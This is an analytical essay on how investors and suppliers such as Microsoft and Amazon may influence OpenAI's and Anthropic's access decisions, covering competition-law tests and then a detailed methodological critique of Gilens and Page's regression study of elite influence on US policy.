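The two boards are less separate than this suggests. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board, and one more was due to leave the company's board within a year. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on both. If the Foundation's directors wanted to overrule the company, they would often have to reverse decisions they had made on its board, so the arrangement probably protects OpenAI from its investors better than it protects the Foundation from OpenAI's management.

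Formal rights were also a poor guide to what happened in November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it offered jobs to Altman and any OpenAI employees who wanted to follow him. Most of the staff threatened to accept, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back. The staff were already angry, so Microsoft's offer wasn't the only reason he returned, but it made their threat much more believable. Microsoft could make the offer because it had money, computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology.

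The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors through its one Class T share. The trust can also remove them, but it doesn't run the company day to day. If Amazon asked for a customer to be admitted to a restricted programme, Anthropic's managers could refuse without worrying that Amazon would vote out the board.

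Anthropic's founders could lose their control under a rule described in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The rule takes effect if their holding company has fewer than three founders for 90 consecutive days. After a further 450 days, Anthropic would cancel the Class F share without paying for it, and ordinary shareholders could gain much more say in general votes.

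On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The share structure helps the company resist pressure from shareholders, but it offers less protection against a supplier that can delay computing capacity or a reseller that brings in a large part of the revenue.

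### Computing contracts and resale

Anthropic has to pay Amazon at least $110 billion for cloud services by April 2036, whether it uses them or not, and can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach. That makes it expensive to leave. However, the guaranteed payments to Amazon are only about an eighth of Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, which total about $895 billion. Having several suppliers limits the damage that any one of them could do, but how much depends on how quickly Anthropic could replace lost capacity, and large data centres take years to build.

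The cloud companies also sell Claude to their own customers. They keep a commission and pass the rest of the payment to Anthropic, according to Clubic. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 and about 44% over the first three quarters. A threat to stop selling Claude would therefore be serious, though some customers would presumably switch to buying directly from Anthropic.

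OpenAI provides the clearest example of a supplier's rights affecting access. In February 2026, Microsoft still had the exclusive right to host ordinary requests to OpenAI's models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise lines up almost exactly* (2026) notes that this included requests arising from OpenAI's new partnership with Amazon. New terms in April let OpenAI work with other cloud providers, and by the autumn Amazon (2026) was listing several GPT-6 models on Bedrock, its service for running AI models. Microsoft's contract had probably kept such models off Bedrock before the new terms. Most customers could still have bought them from OpenAI or Microsoft, so the restriction mainly affected where they bought. It would have mattered more to an organisation that could use only Amazon's cloud, for example because of its security rules.

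The Japan News' *OpenAI Gets $110 Billion in Funding from a Trio of Tech Powerhouses* (2026) reports that Amazon negotiated a deal making it the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses.

Suppliers also depend on developers. OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 2026, or nearly 11%, and still owed Microsoft $7.2 billion for past transactions at the end of the quarter. Cutting OpenAI off would badly hurt Microsoft, and OpenAI's managers know that, so a threat to do it would be hard to believe. A supplier may have more success with pressure that does it little harm. For example, it can share information, as Amazon did when it warned about Fable 5.

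Outsiders rarely see the contracts, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to hand them over. Its staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (FTC, 2025) found that the investors had gained consultation, control and exclusivity rights, along with equity, shares of revenue and large commitments to buy their cloud services. In general, a consultation right obliges a developer to discuss a decision with the investor first, while a control right may let the investor block it. Exclusivity ties the developer or its products to one partner. A right to be consulted could matter even without a veto, because the investor learns of a decision while there is still time to lobby.

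The FTC's staff warned that the partnerships might affect other companies' access to computing power and engineers, but did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) partly disagreed with the staff report and stressed that AI could drive innovation and economic growth. He became the FTC's chair three days later. The staff report is good evidence that investors had obtained more than a share of the profits. It is weaker evidence about late 2026, because the companies have since renegotiated important terms, including Microsoft's exclusivity.

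### The British test of material influence

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can treat an investment as a merger if the investor gains "material influence", the ability to affect the other company's commercial policy without necessarily controlling it. Under its guidance, the CMA presumes that more than 25% of the votes is likely to be enough, because such a holder can usually block special resolutions, which need 75% support. It may also examine a holding of 15% or more, and occasionally a smaller one. It looks at board seats, the investor's expertise and any financial or commercial agreements that make the company dependent on the investor.

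The next level above material influence is de facto control, where the investor effectively decides policy. The highest is a controlling interest, which usually means a majority of the votes. Moving to a higher level can count as a new merger.

Those levels explain why the CMA decided in March 2025 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI under merger law. It believed that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI in 2019 and still had a high level of it, but had not moved up to de facto control. During the inquiry, OpenAI had become freer to buy computing from other companies, which counted against a finding of control.

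Amazon's investment in Anthropic was also not reviewed, but because the deal was too small under the law in force in September 2024. Anthropic's UK turnover was not above £70 million, and the two companies together had less than 25% of any relevant UK market. The CMA therefore did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. Two months later, it concluded that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic.

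A researcher could use the CMA's list of factors, but the CMA's conclusions are about commercial policy in general. For example, Microsoft might have had a lot of influence over where OpenAI bought computing power but none over which users OpenAI banned.

### Market concentration

Competition authorities also measure how far a few companies dominate a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares:

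HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If four developers hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the index is the sum of their squared shares, 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. Squaring gives large companies extra weight, so a merger of the two smallest developers would raise the index to 3,400. US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

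A high score means that a customer refused by one developer has few alternatives. It doesn't show that owners influenced the refusal, because the formula uses the developers' sales, not who owns or runs them. The four developers would score 3,000 whether their founders made every access decision alone or one investor dictated them all.

Economists have modified the HHI to account for investors that own parts of several competitors, as Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia do with OpenAI and Anthropic. If two developers each have half the market, the ordinary HHI is 5,000. If one investor fully owns and controls both, the modified index is 10,000, the same as for a monopoly. If the investor has shares in both but no control, and the people in charge of each developer own nothing in the other, the modified index is still 5,000. Researchers have to specify how much control an investor has before they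 can calculate the modified index, so they can't use it to measure that control.

### Is Glasswing a competition problem?

In April 2026 Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition policy, that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted security programme, could break antitrust law. Singh wanted regulators to oversee the programme so that it did not become a front for an illegal cartel. Several participants compete with one another, and they could also exchange information about products or prices when they meet to discuss security. They also got early use of a powerful model that their smaller rivals could not buy.

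In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court struck down a news agency's rules that let member newspapers obstruct applications from their own competitors. Singh's case would be strong if Glasswing's members could keep rivals out in the same way, but there is no public evidence that they voted on applicants. Anthropic ran the programme, and under US law a single company is usually much freer to choose its customers than a group of competitors is to exclude someone.

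Supporters of such partnerships can reply that some cooperation, such as repairing widely used software, also benefits competitors. In 2014 the FTC and the US Department of Justice said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Investments in developers may also help competition. Money and computing from Amazon and Google helped Anthropic to challenge OpenAI, and Google was funding a competitor to its own Gemini. Stucke and Ezrachi's *Antitrust & AI supply chains* examines how companies could extend their power from one layer of the AI industry to another, and what might prevent this.

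The defence of Glasswing is convincing for sharing and repairing flaws, but much weaker for other uses of the model. A partner that used Mythos Preview to build better products would gain an advantage that had little to do with security. Anthropic could have answered part of Singh's concern by publishing its admission criteria and keeping partners out of decisions about their competitors. Emails in which a partner advised Anthropic to reject a rival would strengthen that concern, because they would be evidence of an attempt to influence access and of a possible antitrust problem.

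## How did Gilens and Page measure elite influence on policy?

Shareholdings and contracts show who could put pressure on a developer, but not how often the pressure works. Measuring that requires many comparable decisions, with a record of what each side wanted and what the outcome was. Political scientists have collected this data for the US federal government, and Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page used it in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) to compare the influence of average citizens, well-off citizens and organised interest groups. They concluded that well-off citizens and interest groups had substantial influence on policy, while average citizens had little or no independent influence.

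Earlier studies had found that federal policy matched majority opinion about two-thirds of the time, which suggested that average citizens had influence. But those studies didn't account for what richer people and interest groups wanted. Because the rich and the majority often agree, policy would often match majority opinion even if officials listened only to the rich.

### Four theories of who governs

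In theories of majoritarian electoral democracy, average citizens decide policy through elections. In the simplest version, voters' opinions lie along a single line, and two parties competing for votes both move towards the voter in the middle. In theories of economic-elite domination, people with high incomes or great wealth decide most important matters, for instance by financing politicians and think tanks. Gilens and Page count Domhoff's work as a landmark of this tradition.

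Pluralist theories explain policy as the result of struggles between organised groups. Majoritarian pluralism holds that the groups together represent the public fairly well, partly because officials who harm people's interests may provoke them to organise. Dahl's study of New Haven comes close to this view. According to biased pluralism, companies and professional associations have the most influence. Millions of people who each have a small stake are hard to organise, because each can leave the work to others and still benefit.

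Each theory predicts how much independent influence different actors have, meaning influence that remains after accounting for what the others want.

| Theory | Average citizens | Economic elites | All interest groups | Mass-based groups | Business groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majoritarian electoral democracy | Substantial | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
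| Economic-elite domination | Some | Substantial | Some | Little or none | Some |
| Majoritarian pluralism | Some | Little or none | Substantial | Substantial | Substantial |
| Biased pluralism | Little or none | Little or none | Some | Some | Substantial |

Mass-based groups are mostly membership organisations, such as trade unions and the National Rifle Association. The theories are simplified, and more than one could be partly right.

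### The 1,779 proposals

Gilens and a team of assistants collected 1,923 questions from national opinion polls conducted between 1981 and 2002. Each question asked whether people favoured or opposed a specific change in federal policy, with no conditions attached. The team kept 1,779 cases after dropping 144 in which the poll had no breakdown by income, the proposal involved a constitutional amendment or a Supreme Court ruling, or the government had made only a partial or unclear change.

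For each proposed change, the team searched news reports, government data and academic papers to find out whether the government adopted it within four years of the poll. They recorded 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. The government adopted 588 of the proposed changes, mostly within two years.

Pollsters ask about prominent issues, so the data contain few obscure matters such as a tax break for one company. Some issues also appear several times, so the 1,779 questions cover fewer than 1,779 separate political disputes. At least nine of them concern the North American Free Trade Agreement.

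But pollsters also ask about ideas that Congress never seriously considers, so the study covers some of what Bachrach and Baratz called non-decisions, which a study of votes in Congress would miss. Its data can't show whether officials considered and rejected a proposal or ignored it. The study also leaves out anything that no pollster thought to ask about.

### Estimating support at each income level

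Polls put people into income brackets, and the brackets differ from one poll to the next. Gilens converted them into percentiles, so that a person at the 90th percentile has a higher income than 90% of the population. If the lowest bracket in a poll holds 20% of respondents and the next holds 30%, the brackets cover percentiles 0 to 20 and 20 to 50, and their midpoints are 10 and 35. Everyone in a bracket gets its midpoint. For each question, Gilens then fitted a curve:

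ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bI + cI²

Here p is the probability that someone supports the proposal, and I is the person's income percentile, written as a number from 0 to 1. The coefficients a, b and c take the values that best fit the answers. The squared term lets the curve bend, for example if people with middle incomes support a proposal more than either the rich or the poor do.

Suppose the fit for one question gives a = −1, b = 1 and c = 0.5. At the 50th income percentile, the right-hand side is −0.375, which corresponds to 41% support. At the 90th, it is 0.305, or 58% support. Gilens and Page used the 50th-percentile estimates for average citizens and the 90th-percentile estimates for economic elites. They found that the 50th-percentile estimates were almost identical to estimates of the median opinion, although the views of people with median incomes need not match the median view.

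The left-hand side of the formula is the log-odds of support. Gilens and Page also used log-odds instead of percentages when they related support to policy. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while a rise from 85% to 95% adds 1.21. Weighting the second rise more heavily makes sense if what matters is the share of opponents persuaded, which is a fifth in the first case and two-thirds in the second. But this is an assumption, and politicians may care more about whether support passes 50% than about whether it reaches 95%.

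### Scoring the interest groups

Gilens took most of the interest groups from *Fortune* magazine's "Power 25" lists of the most powerful lobbies in Washington. He added ten industries with very high lobbying spending, because the lists seemed to neglect some major business interests. There were 43 groups and industries in all. For each proposal, the team judged whether each group that got involved was strongly or somewhat in favour, or strongly or somewhat opposed. The score is:

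ln(strongly in favour + ½ × somewhat in favour + 1) − ln(strongly opposed + ½ × somewhat opposed + 1)

If three groups are strongly in favour, two are somewhat in favour and one is strongly opposed, the score is ln 5 − ln 2, or about 0.92. The logarithm makes each additional group on the same side count for less. A second strong supporter adds 0.41, while an eleventh adds only 0.09. The 1 inside each bracket avoids taking the logarithm of zero when a side has no groups.

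Counting groups is a crude measure of pressure because it leaves out how much each group spent and how hard it tried. A team led by political scientist Frank Baumgartner had measured the resources on each side of 98 issues in detail. A simple count of powerful groups had a correlation of 0.73 with that measure (1 would be a perfect match). The count is therefore a reasonable substitute across many issues, though it could be badly wrong about any one.

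### What the regression found

Gilens and Page combined the three measures in a regression, a formula that estimates how an outcome changes with several variables at once:

Policy change = α + β₁ × citizens + β₂ × elites + β₃ × groups + error

They first tried each measure alone, then all three together, and corrected for errors in the measures.

| | Coefficient when entered alone | Coefficient when entered together |
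|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Each measure is scaled from 0 to 1, so its coefficient is the estimated change in the probability of adoption between the measure's lowest and highest values. When each measure is used alone, the proposals average citizens like most are 64 percentage points more likely to become policy than those they like least. The difference is 81 points for economic elites, and 59 points between the proposals interest groups support most and those they oppose most.

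The coefficients in the last column compare proposals that are alike on the other two measures. When elites and interest groups hold the same positions, the proposals average citizens like most are only 3 percentage points more likely to pass than those they like least. That difference is too small to distinguish from zero, although the usual margin of error also allows an effect of up to about 19 points. The coefficients for elites and interest groups hardly fall when the other measures are held constant.

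Gilens and Page therefore infer that elites and interest groups have independent influence on policy and average citizens do not. On their reading, average citizens' support seemed to matter when it was the only predictor in the model only because average citizens often agree with the well-off. That agreement is also why average citizens still get many of the policies they want.

Few proposals are at the extremes, so Gilens and Page also gave a more realistic comparison. With average citizens evenly divided and interest groups balanced, a proposal has about an 18% chance of adoption if 20% of economic elites support it and about a 45% chance if 80% do. The difference is 27 points rather than 76 because 20% to 80% covers only about a third of the range of log-odds. The chance is 16% if five interest groups are strongly opposed and none are in favour, and 47% if five are strongly in favour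 and none are opposed. It stays near 30% whether few or many average citizens are in favour.

The 27 points resemble Dahl's measure of power, the difference in the probability of an outcome depending on what someone does. They equal it only if nothing else explains why elite support and adoption go together, and officials' own opinions might. Members of Congress are themselves well-off, so if they vote for what they believe in, policy will follow the views of well-off people without anyone having influenced them. The regression has no variable for officials' opinions, so its estimate of economic elites' influence would include this effect.

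Gilens and Page also analyzed business groups and mass-based groups separately. The coefficients were 0.43 for business groups and 0.24 for mass-based groups, and the results for citizens and elites barely changed. A single business group seemed to have about as much influence as a single mass-based group, but roughly twice as many business groups took part in the average dispute. On the 369 proposals where both kinds of group took a position, the coefficients were 0.48 for business groups and 0.09 for mass-based groups.

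No single theory predicted this whole pattern. The strong result for elites fits economic-elite domination, and the advantage of business groups fits biased pluralism. The groups' combined positions were almost unrelated to what average citizens wanted (a correlation of 0.04), which is further evidence against majoritarian pluralism.

### How much the model leaves unexplained

The regression with all three measures has an R-squared of 0.074, which means it accounts for 7.4% of the variation in outcomes. R-squared is often low when the outcome is yes or no. Suppose half of all proposals have an 18% chance of adoption and the other half have a 45% chance. A researcher who knew exactly which were which would still get an R-squared of only about 0.08, because most proposals fail even in the more promising half. An actor can therefore more than double a proposal's chances even when R-squared is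 very low. A high R-squared would not prove influence either, because Dahl's chameleon, who always joins the winning side, would predict every outcome.

The low figure means that the preferences of citizens, elites and groups, as measured here, poorly predict whether any particular proposal is adopted. Gilens and Page suggested that their measures of elites and groups were imperfect, in which case both would have more influence than they estimated. They also accepted that the four theories might omit important causes, or that policy might be idiosyncratic, and said that their data could not settle the matter. "Domination" is a strong word for what they found, because even when economic elites and interest groups both strongly supported a change, the government adopted it only about 56% of the time.

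### Are people at the 90th percentile an elite?

A household at the 90th percentile had an income of about $146,000 in 2012. Gilens and Page conceded that such people are neither very rich nor very elite. The political scientist Peter Enns makes this a central objection in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (2026). He puts the 90th percentile at just over $155,000 of family income in 2022, roughly what two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. The two figures count income differently, so they can't be compared to measure income growth. Some political networks of the superrich expect members to donate more than $155,000 every year, so it would be surprising if families like the teachers' dominated American politics.

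Gilens and Page anticipated this kind of objection, arguing that the views of people at the 90th percentile differ from the average in the same direction as those of the truly wealthy, but by less. In a large 2011 national survey with 13 policy questions, the opinions of the top 2% of earners correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10%, but at only 0.69 with those of the average respondent. If the 90th percentile is an imperfect proxy for the truly wealthy, they reasoned, the truly wealthy probably have more influence than the regression suggests. Enns quotes a 2017 book in which Page and Gilens said they suspected that much of the influence they had detected belonged to multimillionaires and billionaires.

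This reply makes the result more believable but changes what the result is about. If billionaires have the influence, people at the 90th percentile may have none. They would get their way because they happen to agree with someone more powerful, which is what Gilens and Page say about average citizens. The regression cannot separate these possibilities because it contains no measure of what billionaires want. The evidence that the affluent and the very rich think alike is also thin. The top 2% in the 2011 survey consisted of 76 people with family incomes of at least $350,000, a cutoff far below the level of billionaires.

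To study richer Americans, roughly the top 4% of earners, Page and a co-author combined three national surveys. This group was more liberal than the average American on social questions and more conservative on economic ones. For *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans* (2013), Page, Bartels and Seawright ran a pilot survey of the wealthiest 1% or 2% of people in the Chicago area. The respondents were very active in politics and considerably more conservative than the general public on taxes, regulation and especially social welfare.

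Eight of the Chicago questions also appeared in a national survey. On those, the top quarter of earners generally stood about halfway between the average citizen and the wealthy. This supports the claim that the affluent differ from the average citizen in the same direction as the wealthy do, at least on matters such as taxes and welfare. But it also shows that the views of the affluent can be far from those of the wealthy, for whom they serve as a proxy. The Chicago survey did not test whether its wealthy respondents had changed any policy.

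### What this means for studying a few owners

A study of AI developers' owners would concern a handful of named companies and people, so it could not rely on a stand-in like the 90th percentile. If a researcher used the average position of large technology companies to estimate what Amazon wants, the estimate could be wrong in the kind of case that could reveal Amazon's influence. For example, Amazon might want Anthropic to admit an Amazon cloud customer to a restricted programme, while competing cloud companies would want that customer kept out. Individual differences mostly cancel out in a survey of thousands of people, but not among three or four owners.

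Billionaires rarely agree to interviews, so Page and his colleagues searched the web for the public statements and recorded actions of the 100 wealthiest American billionaires. Page described this method in *A Welcome New Twist on America's Tax Future*, an interview on Inequality.org. The same could be done for investors in AI companies, but it would miss whatever they said in private, and an investor that can telephone a developer's chief executive has little need to make a public statement.

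Gilens's method for interest groups is a better model for owners than his method for income levels, because it records each named group's position separately. Two problems would need fixing. The score treats a group that takes no position as having no effect, which would be a mistake for a company like U.S. Steel in Gary, whose wishes people anticipated. It also gives every group the same weight, so Amazon would count no more than a minor shareholder in Anthropic. Entering Amazon's position as a separate variable would avoid the second problem, but only if Amazon had taken a known position on many access decisions.

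## Can regression separate groups that mostly want the same thing?

Gilens and Page's result for average citizens depends on the few proposals about which citizens and economic elites feel differently. Across the 1,779 proposals, the two groups' measured support has a correlation of 0.94. Each group's support also has a similar relationship with policy when analyzed separately. In *Affluence and Influence*, Gilens (2012) estimated that a proposal's chance of adoption rises from 21% to 42% as support among people with median incomes goes from 20% to 80%. For people at the 90th income percentile, it rises from 17% to 45%. Economic elites appear to have a lot of influence and average citizens almost none only when both groups are in the same regression.

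Collinearity, a strong correlation between explanatory variables, makes their separate effects hard to estimate. It can also make other faults in a study much worse.

### Two investors who usually agree

Suppose two investors, A and B, each take a position on 100 applications to a developer's restricted programme. Both support 45 and both oppose another 45. Of the last ten, A alone supports five and B alone supports the other five. The correlation between their positions is 0.8.

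The developer admits 36 of the 45 applicants that both investors support (80%) and 18 of the 45 that both oppose (40%). A regression therefore estimates that the two investors have a combined effect of 40 percentage points, but only the other ten cases show how to divide it between them. If the developer admits three of the five applicants that only A supports and two of the five that only B supports, the difference is 20 points, and the regression gives A an effect of 30 points and B an effect of 10.

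If the developer had turned down one more of A's applicants, the two effects would have been equal. If it had also admitted one more of B's, B's effect would have been 30 points and A's 10. Changing two decisions out of 100 reverses the ranking, while the combined effect stays at 40 points.

### What the overlap costs

The standard error of an estimate is roughly how far it would typically be from the truth because of chance alone. When a regression has two explanatory variables with a correlation of r, the overlap multiplies the variance of each estimate (the square of its standard error) by the variance inflation factor:

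VIF = 1 / (1 − r²)

| Correlation between the two groups | VIF | Standard error multiplied by | Proposals with unrelated views that would give the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1,779 |
| 0.78 (after Gilens and Page's correction) | 2.6 | 1.6 | About 700 |
| 0.94 (as measured) | 8.6 | 2.9 | About 210 |

A common rule of thumb treats a VIF of 10 as a problem, though *Linear regression reporting practices for health researchers, a cross-sectional meta-research study* notes that some statisticians worry at 3. Neither threshold means much without the sample size, because a study with 1,779 cases can lose most of its precision and still be useful, unlike a study with 50.

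The formula fits Gilens and Page's results from ordinary regression. The standard error was 0.08 when they included each group on its own and 0.24, about three times as large, when they included both groups and the interest groups together.

Gilens and Page's regression gave a coefficient of −0.93 for average citizens and 1.66 for economic elites. Taken literally, the proposals citizens liked most were 93 percentage points less likely to pass than those they liked least, and the proposals elites liked most were 166 points more likely to pass, which is impossible. Chance is unlikely to explain the negative coefficient, which is nearly four standard errors below zero. Kalnins (2018), in *Multicollinearity*, found 64 articles in one management journal with the same pattern of large, opposite and apparently significant coefficients on correlated variables, and showed that such results can be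 false positives. Gilens and Page called their own coefficients implausible and attributed them to errors in the polls.

### Removing the errors that two groups share

Some polling errors affect rich and poor respondents alike. In 1981, one pollster asked whether people favoured selling AWACS, an airborne radar system, to Saudi Arabia. Another first explained that supporters expected the sale to help Saudi Arabia defend itself and that opponents feared its use against Israel. If the longer wording lowered support at every income level, it would make rich and poor respondents' opinions look more alike than they were.

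Gilens estimated the size of this problem from questions that pollsters had asked in more than one way. He found 161 sets of questions, 387 questions in all, with each set about essentially the same policy in the same calendar year. The calculation uses covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together (correlation is covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1).

He first calculated the covariance between the two groups' support on the same version of a question. He then paired one group's support on one version with the other group's support on a different version. A quirk of wording that moves both groups contributes to the first covariance but not to the second, so the gap between them is an estimate of shared error:

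Share due to error = (same-version covariance − different-version covariance) / same-version covariance

The share was 17% for the 50th and 90th percentiles, so Gilens and Page reduced the covariance in their regression by 17%. This lowered the correlation from 0.94 to 0.78 (0.94 × 0.83), and the coefficients became the familiar 0.03 for average citizens and 0.76 for elites.

It is possible to see why such a modest correction made so much difference. Leave out the interest groups, whose positions were almost unrelated to either group's views, and put everything in standard units (so that each variable has a standard deviation of 1). The coefficient for average citizens is then:

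b = (c − r × e) / (1 − r²)

Here c is the correlation between citizens' support and adoption, and e is the same correlation for elites. Gilens and Page's results imply that c is about 0.176 and e about 0.221. When r is 0.94, the numerator is 0.176 − 0.208, which is negative. When r is 0.78, it is 0.176 − 0.172, which is almost zero. The estimate for citizens is close to zero because the correction happens to make those two numbers nearly equal.

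The correction also brought the standard errors back down to 0.08, the same as when each group was analyzed on its own. A correlation of 0.78 would normally raise them to about 0.13. The polls contained no more information than before, so the extra precision must come from treating 17% as exactly right, although it is an estimate from 161 sets of questions. Allowing for uncertainty in the 17% would widen the margin of error.

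### Bashir's simulation and Gilens's reply

In 2015 Omar Bashir, a political scientist at Princeton, tested whether this method could find no influence where citizens had some. He generated artificial data in which the preferences of average citizens and elites had a correlation of 0.78, and he chose the true coefficients himself. In the case that drew most attention, the coefficients were 0.41 for average citizens, 0.76 for elites and 0.56 for interest groups. Bashir used these to calculate an outcome for each artificial proposal, converted it to a yes or a no, and ran a linear regression to see whether it recovered the coefficients.

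In more than 20% of trials, the estimate for citizens was 0.05 or lower, which Gilens and Page would have called essentially zero. Even when Bashir gave citizens the same true coefficient as interest groups, 0.56, the estimate was that low in more than 10% of trials. The problem disappeared when he reduced the correlation between the two groups. He concluded that the method was too unreliable to measure average citizens' influence.

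Gilens replied in 2016 that the simulation had two faults. Converting the outcome to yes or no had shrunk the true coefficients, so the one for citizens in the artificial data was 0.30, not 0.41. Bashir had also discarded about 95% of his datasets, keeping only those in which each group's coefficient, when estimated alone, was close to the one in the real data. Gilens reran the code without either step.

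| Simulation | True coefficient Bashir or Gilens chose for citizens | Average estimate | Datasets kept | Estimates of 0.05 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bashir's procedure | 0.41 | 0.11 | 5.3% | 18.5% |
| No filter and no yes-or-no outcome | 0.41 | 0.41 | 100% | 0.7% |
| No filter and no yes-or-no outcome | 0.03 | 0.03 | 100% | 57.6% |

Gilens is right to object to the filter, which was meant to make the artificial data resemble the real data. The formula above shows that once c, e and r are all close to their real values, the estimate for citizens must be close to the real estimate too, whatever true coefficient the researcher started with. The filter therefore nearly guarantees the result that Bashir reported as a failure of the method.

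Gilens's rerun is less conclusive about the yes-or-no outcome. The government either adopts a proposal or doesn't, so a realistic simulation should keep the yes-or-no outcome and use larger starting values to offset the shrinkage. Gilens instead removed it along with the filter. He also ran a version that removed only the filter, which produced the 0.30, but he didn't report how often its estimates for citizens were close to zero.

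A rough calculation suggests it wasn't often enough to support Bashir's figure. With a standard error of 0.13, an estimate of 0.05 is 2.8 standard errors below a true value of 0.41, and chance would produce an estimate that low about 0.3% of the time. If the true value is 0.30, chance would do so about 3% of the time, which is still far below 20%.

Bashir also claimed that a high correlation between explanatory variables violates an assumption of linear regression, but only a perfect correlation does, because every way of dividing the combined effect between the variables then fits the data equally well. A high but imperfect correlation makes the estimates less precise but doesn't bias them, and the standard errors normally reflect the lost precision.

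Gilens therefore had the stronger argument about chance. If the regression is correctly specified and the 17% is accurate, a true coefficient of 0.41 for citizens would very rarely produce an estimate near zero. But both men's simulations assumed those two conditions. Bashir built his artificial data to match the corrected preferences, so neither he nor Gilens tested whether the correction was right.

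### When the model is slightly wrong

Regression assumes that the explanatory variables are unrelated to everything else that affects the outcome. This is rarely quite true, and when the variables are highly correlated with each other, a small violation can change the estimates a lot. Winship and Western (2016) therefore argue that collinearity is only partly a problem of large standard errors that more data can solve.

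Suppose something that Gilens and Page left out, such as officials' own opinions, has a small covariance with average citizens' support (0.02 in standard units) and none with elites' support. If the two groups' views were unrelated, this would shift the estimate for citizens by 0.02. At a correlation of 0.94, the error grows by the same factor as the variance, 8.6, so the estimate shifts by 0.17. The estimate for elites shifts by 0.16 in the opposite direction, and their entire estimated effect is only 0.21 in the same units.

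After the correction, the multiplier is 2.6 and the shift for citizens is 0.05. On Gilens and Page's scale, that shift is still almost 0.2, enough to turn a coefficient of 0.03 into one above 0.2. Collecting ten times as many proposals would shrink the standard errors but leave this error unchanged.

Favero's *Revisiting Multicollinearity* (2016) makes a similar point about studies that report significant results. Collinearity can still do harm in these studies if there are errors in measurement or in the form of the model. Many scholars think it can't, but Favero agrees only if every assumption of the regression holds perfectly. Gilens's defence of his standard errors was correct, but it doesn't address this objection.

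The same problem affects medical research. *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) examines smoking and lung cancer. Smoking has become more closely tied to social and economic position over time, so estimates from recent data are more sensitive to unmeasured confounders. The effect of smoking on lung cancer is so large that this hardly threatens the basic finding. Effects in studies of political influence are much smaller, and a modest unmeasured confounder could account for much of them.

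Winship and Western propose stating in advance how large the connection between the explanatory variables and the omitted causes might plausibly be, then calculating a margin of error that includes this uncertainty. The margin is only as good as that guess, but the ordinary margin also relies on one, because it assumes the connection is exactly zero.

### How much depends on the 17%

Since the coefficient for citizens depends so heavily on r, it also depends on the share of covariance that Gilens attributed to error. The formula gives approximate results for other shares.

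| Share of covariance treated as error | Correlation after correction | Average citizens | Economic elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.94 | −1.0 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 0.85 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 17% | 0.78 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| 25% | 0.71 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

In the supplement to his 2026 paper, Enns argues that 17% is too high, because Gilens's method counts every difference between two versions of a question as shared error. Some of the differences may be real. The polls in a set can be months apart, and events may have changed the minds of rich and average people together. People may also have answered differently because they noticed that the questions were not quite the same. One pair concerned companies that violate people's privacy. Support for a law that could put such companies out of business was lower than support for making the violations a crime, by 15 points at the median income and 13 points at the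 90th percentile. A sensible person could favour one penalty and oppose the other.

Gilens could answer that the regression needs a measure of what people thought of the policy the government was considering, so even a sincere reaction to one pollster's wording is noise. This answer is more convincing for the AWACS questions, which describe one sale, than for the privacy questions, which describe two laws.

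Enns also simulated pairs of questions that differed only through random sampling error. The median gap was 17.7% of what Gilens had attributed to shared error between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and the gaps ranged from 0.7% to 65.3%. But independent sampling errors should lower Gilens's 17% estimate as often as they raise it, so the simulation is better evidence that the estimate is uncertain than that it is too high.

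To find out how much this matters, Enns reran the analysis in Gilens's book, which includes the 10th percentile as well as the 50th and 90th. He tried every whole percentage from 1% up to just below Gilens's estimate for each pair of groups, 3,744 combinations in all. In 12.0% of them, people with low or median incomes had a statistically significant positive effect on policy. In 56.1%, they had either that or a significant negative effect of the kind Gilens had called implausible. These are shares of the assumptions Enns tried, not probabilities, and some combinations are much less likely than others. Still, the finding of no influence depends on the correction being about the right size.

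They don't establish that average citizens have more influence than Gilens and Page thought. If the true share of error is below 17%, the estimate for citizens falls, as the table above shows. A negative effect is hard to believe, so something else in the model is probably wrong.

Enns also tried correcting the measures for random error that affects each group separately, and compared the results for Gilens and Page's regression.

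| Correction | Average citizens | Economic elites | Interest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error only (Gilens and Page's method) | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Random error only | 0.98 | −0.18 | 0.55 |
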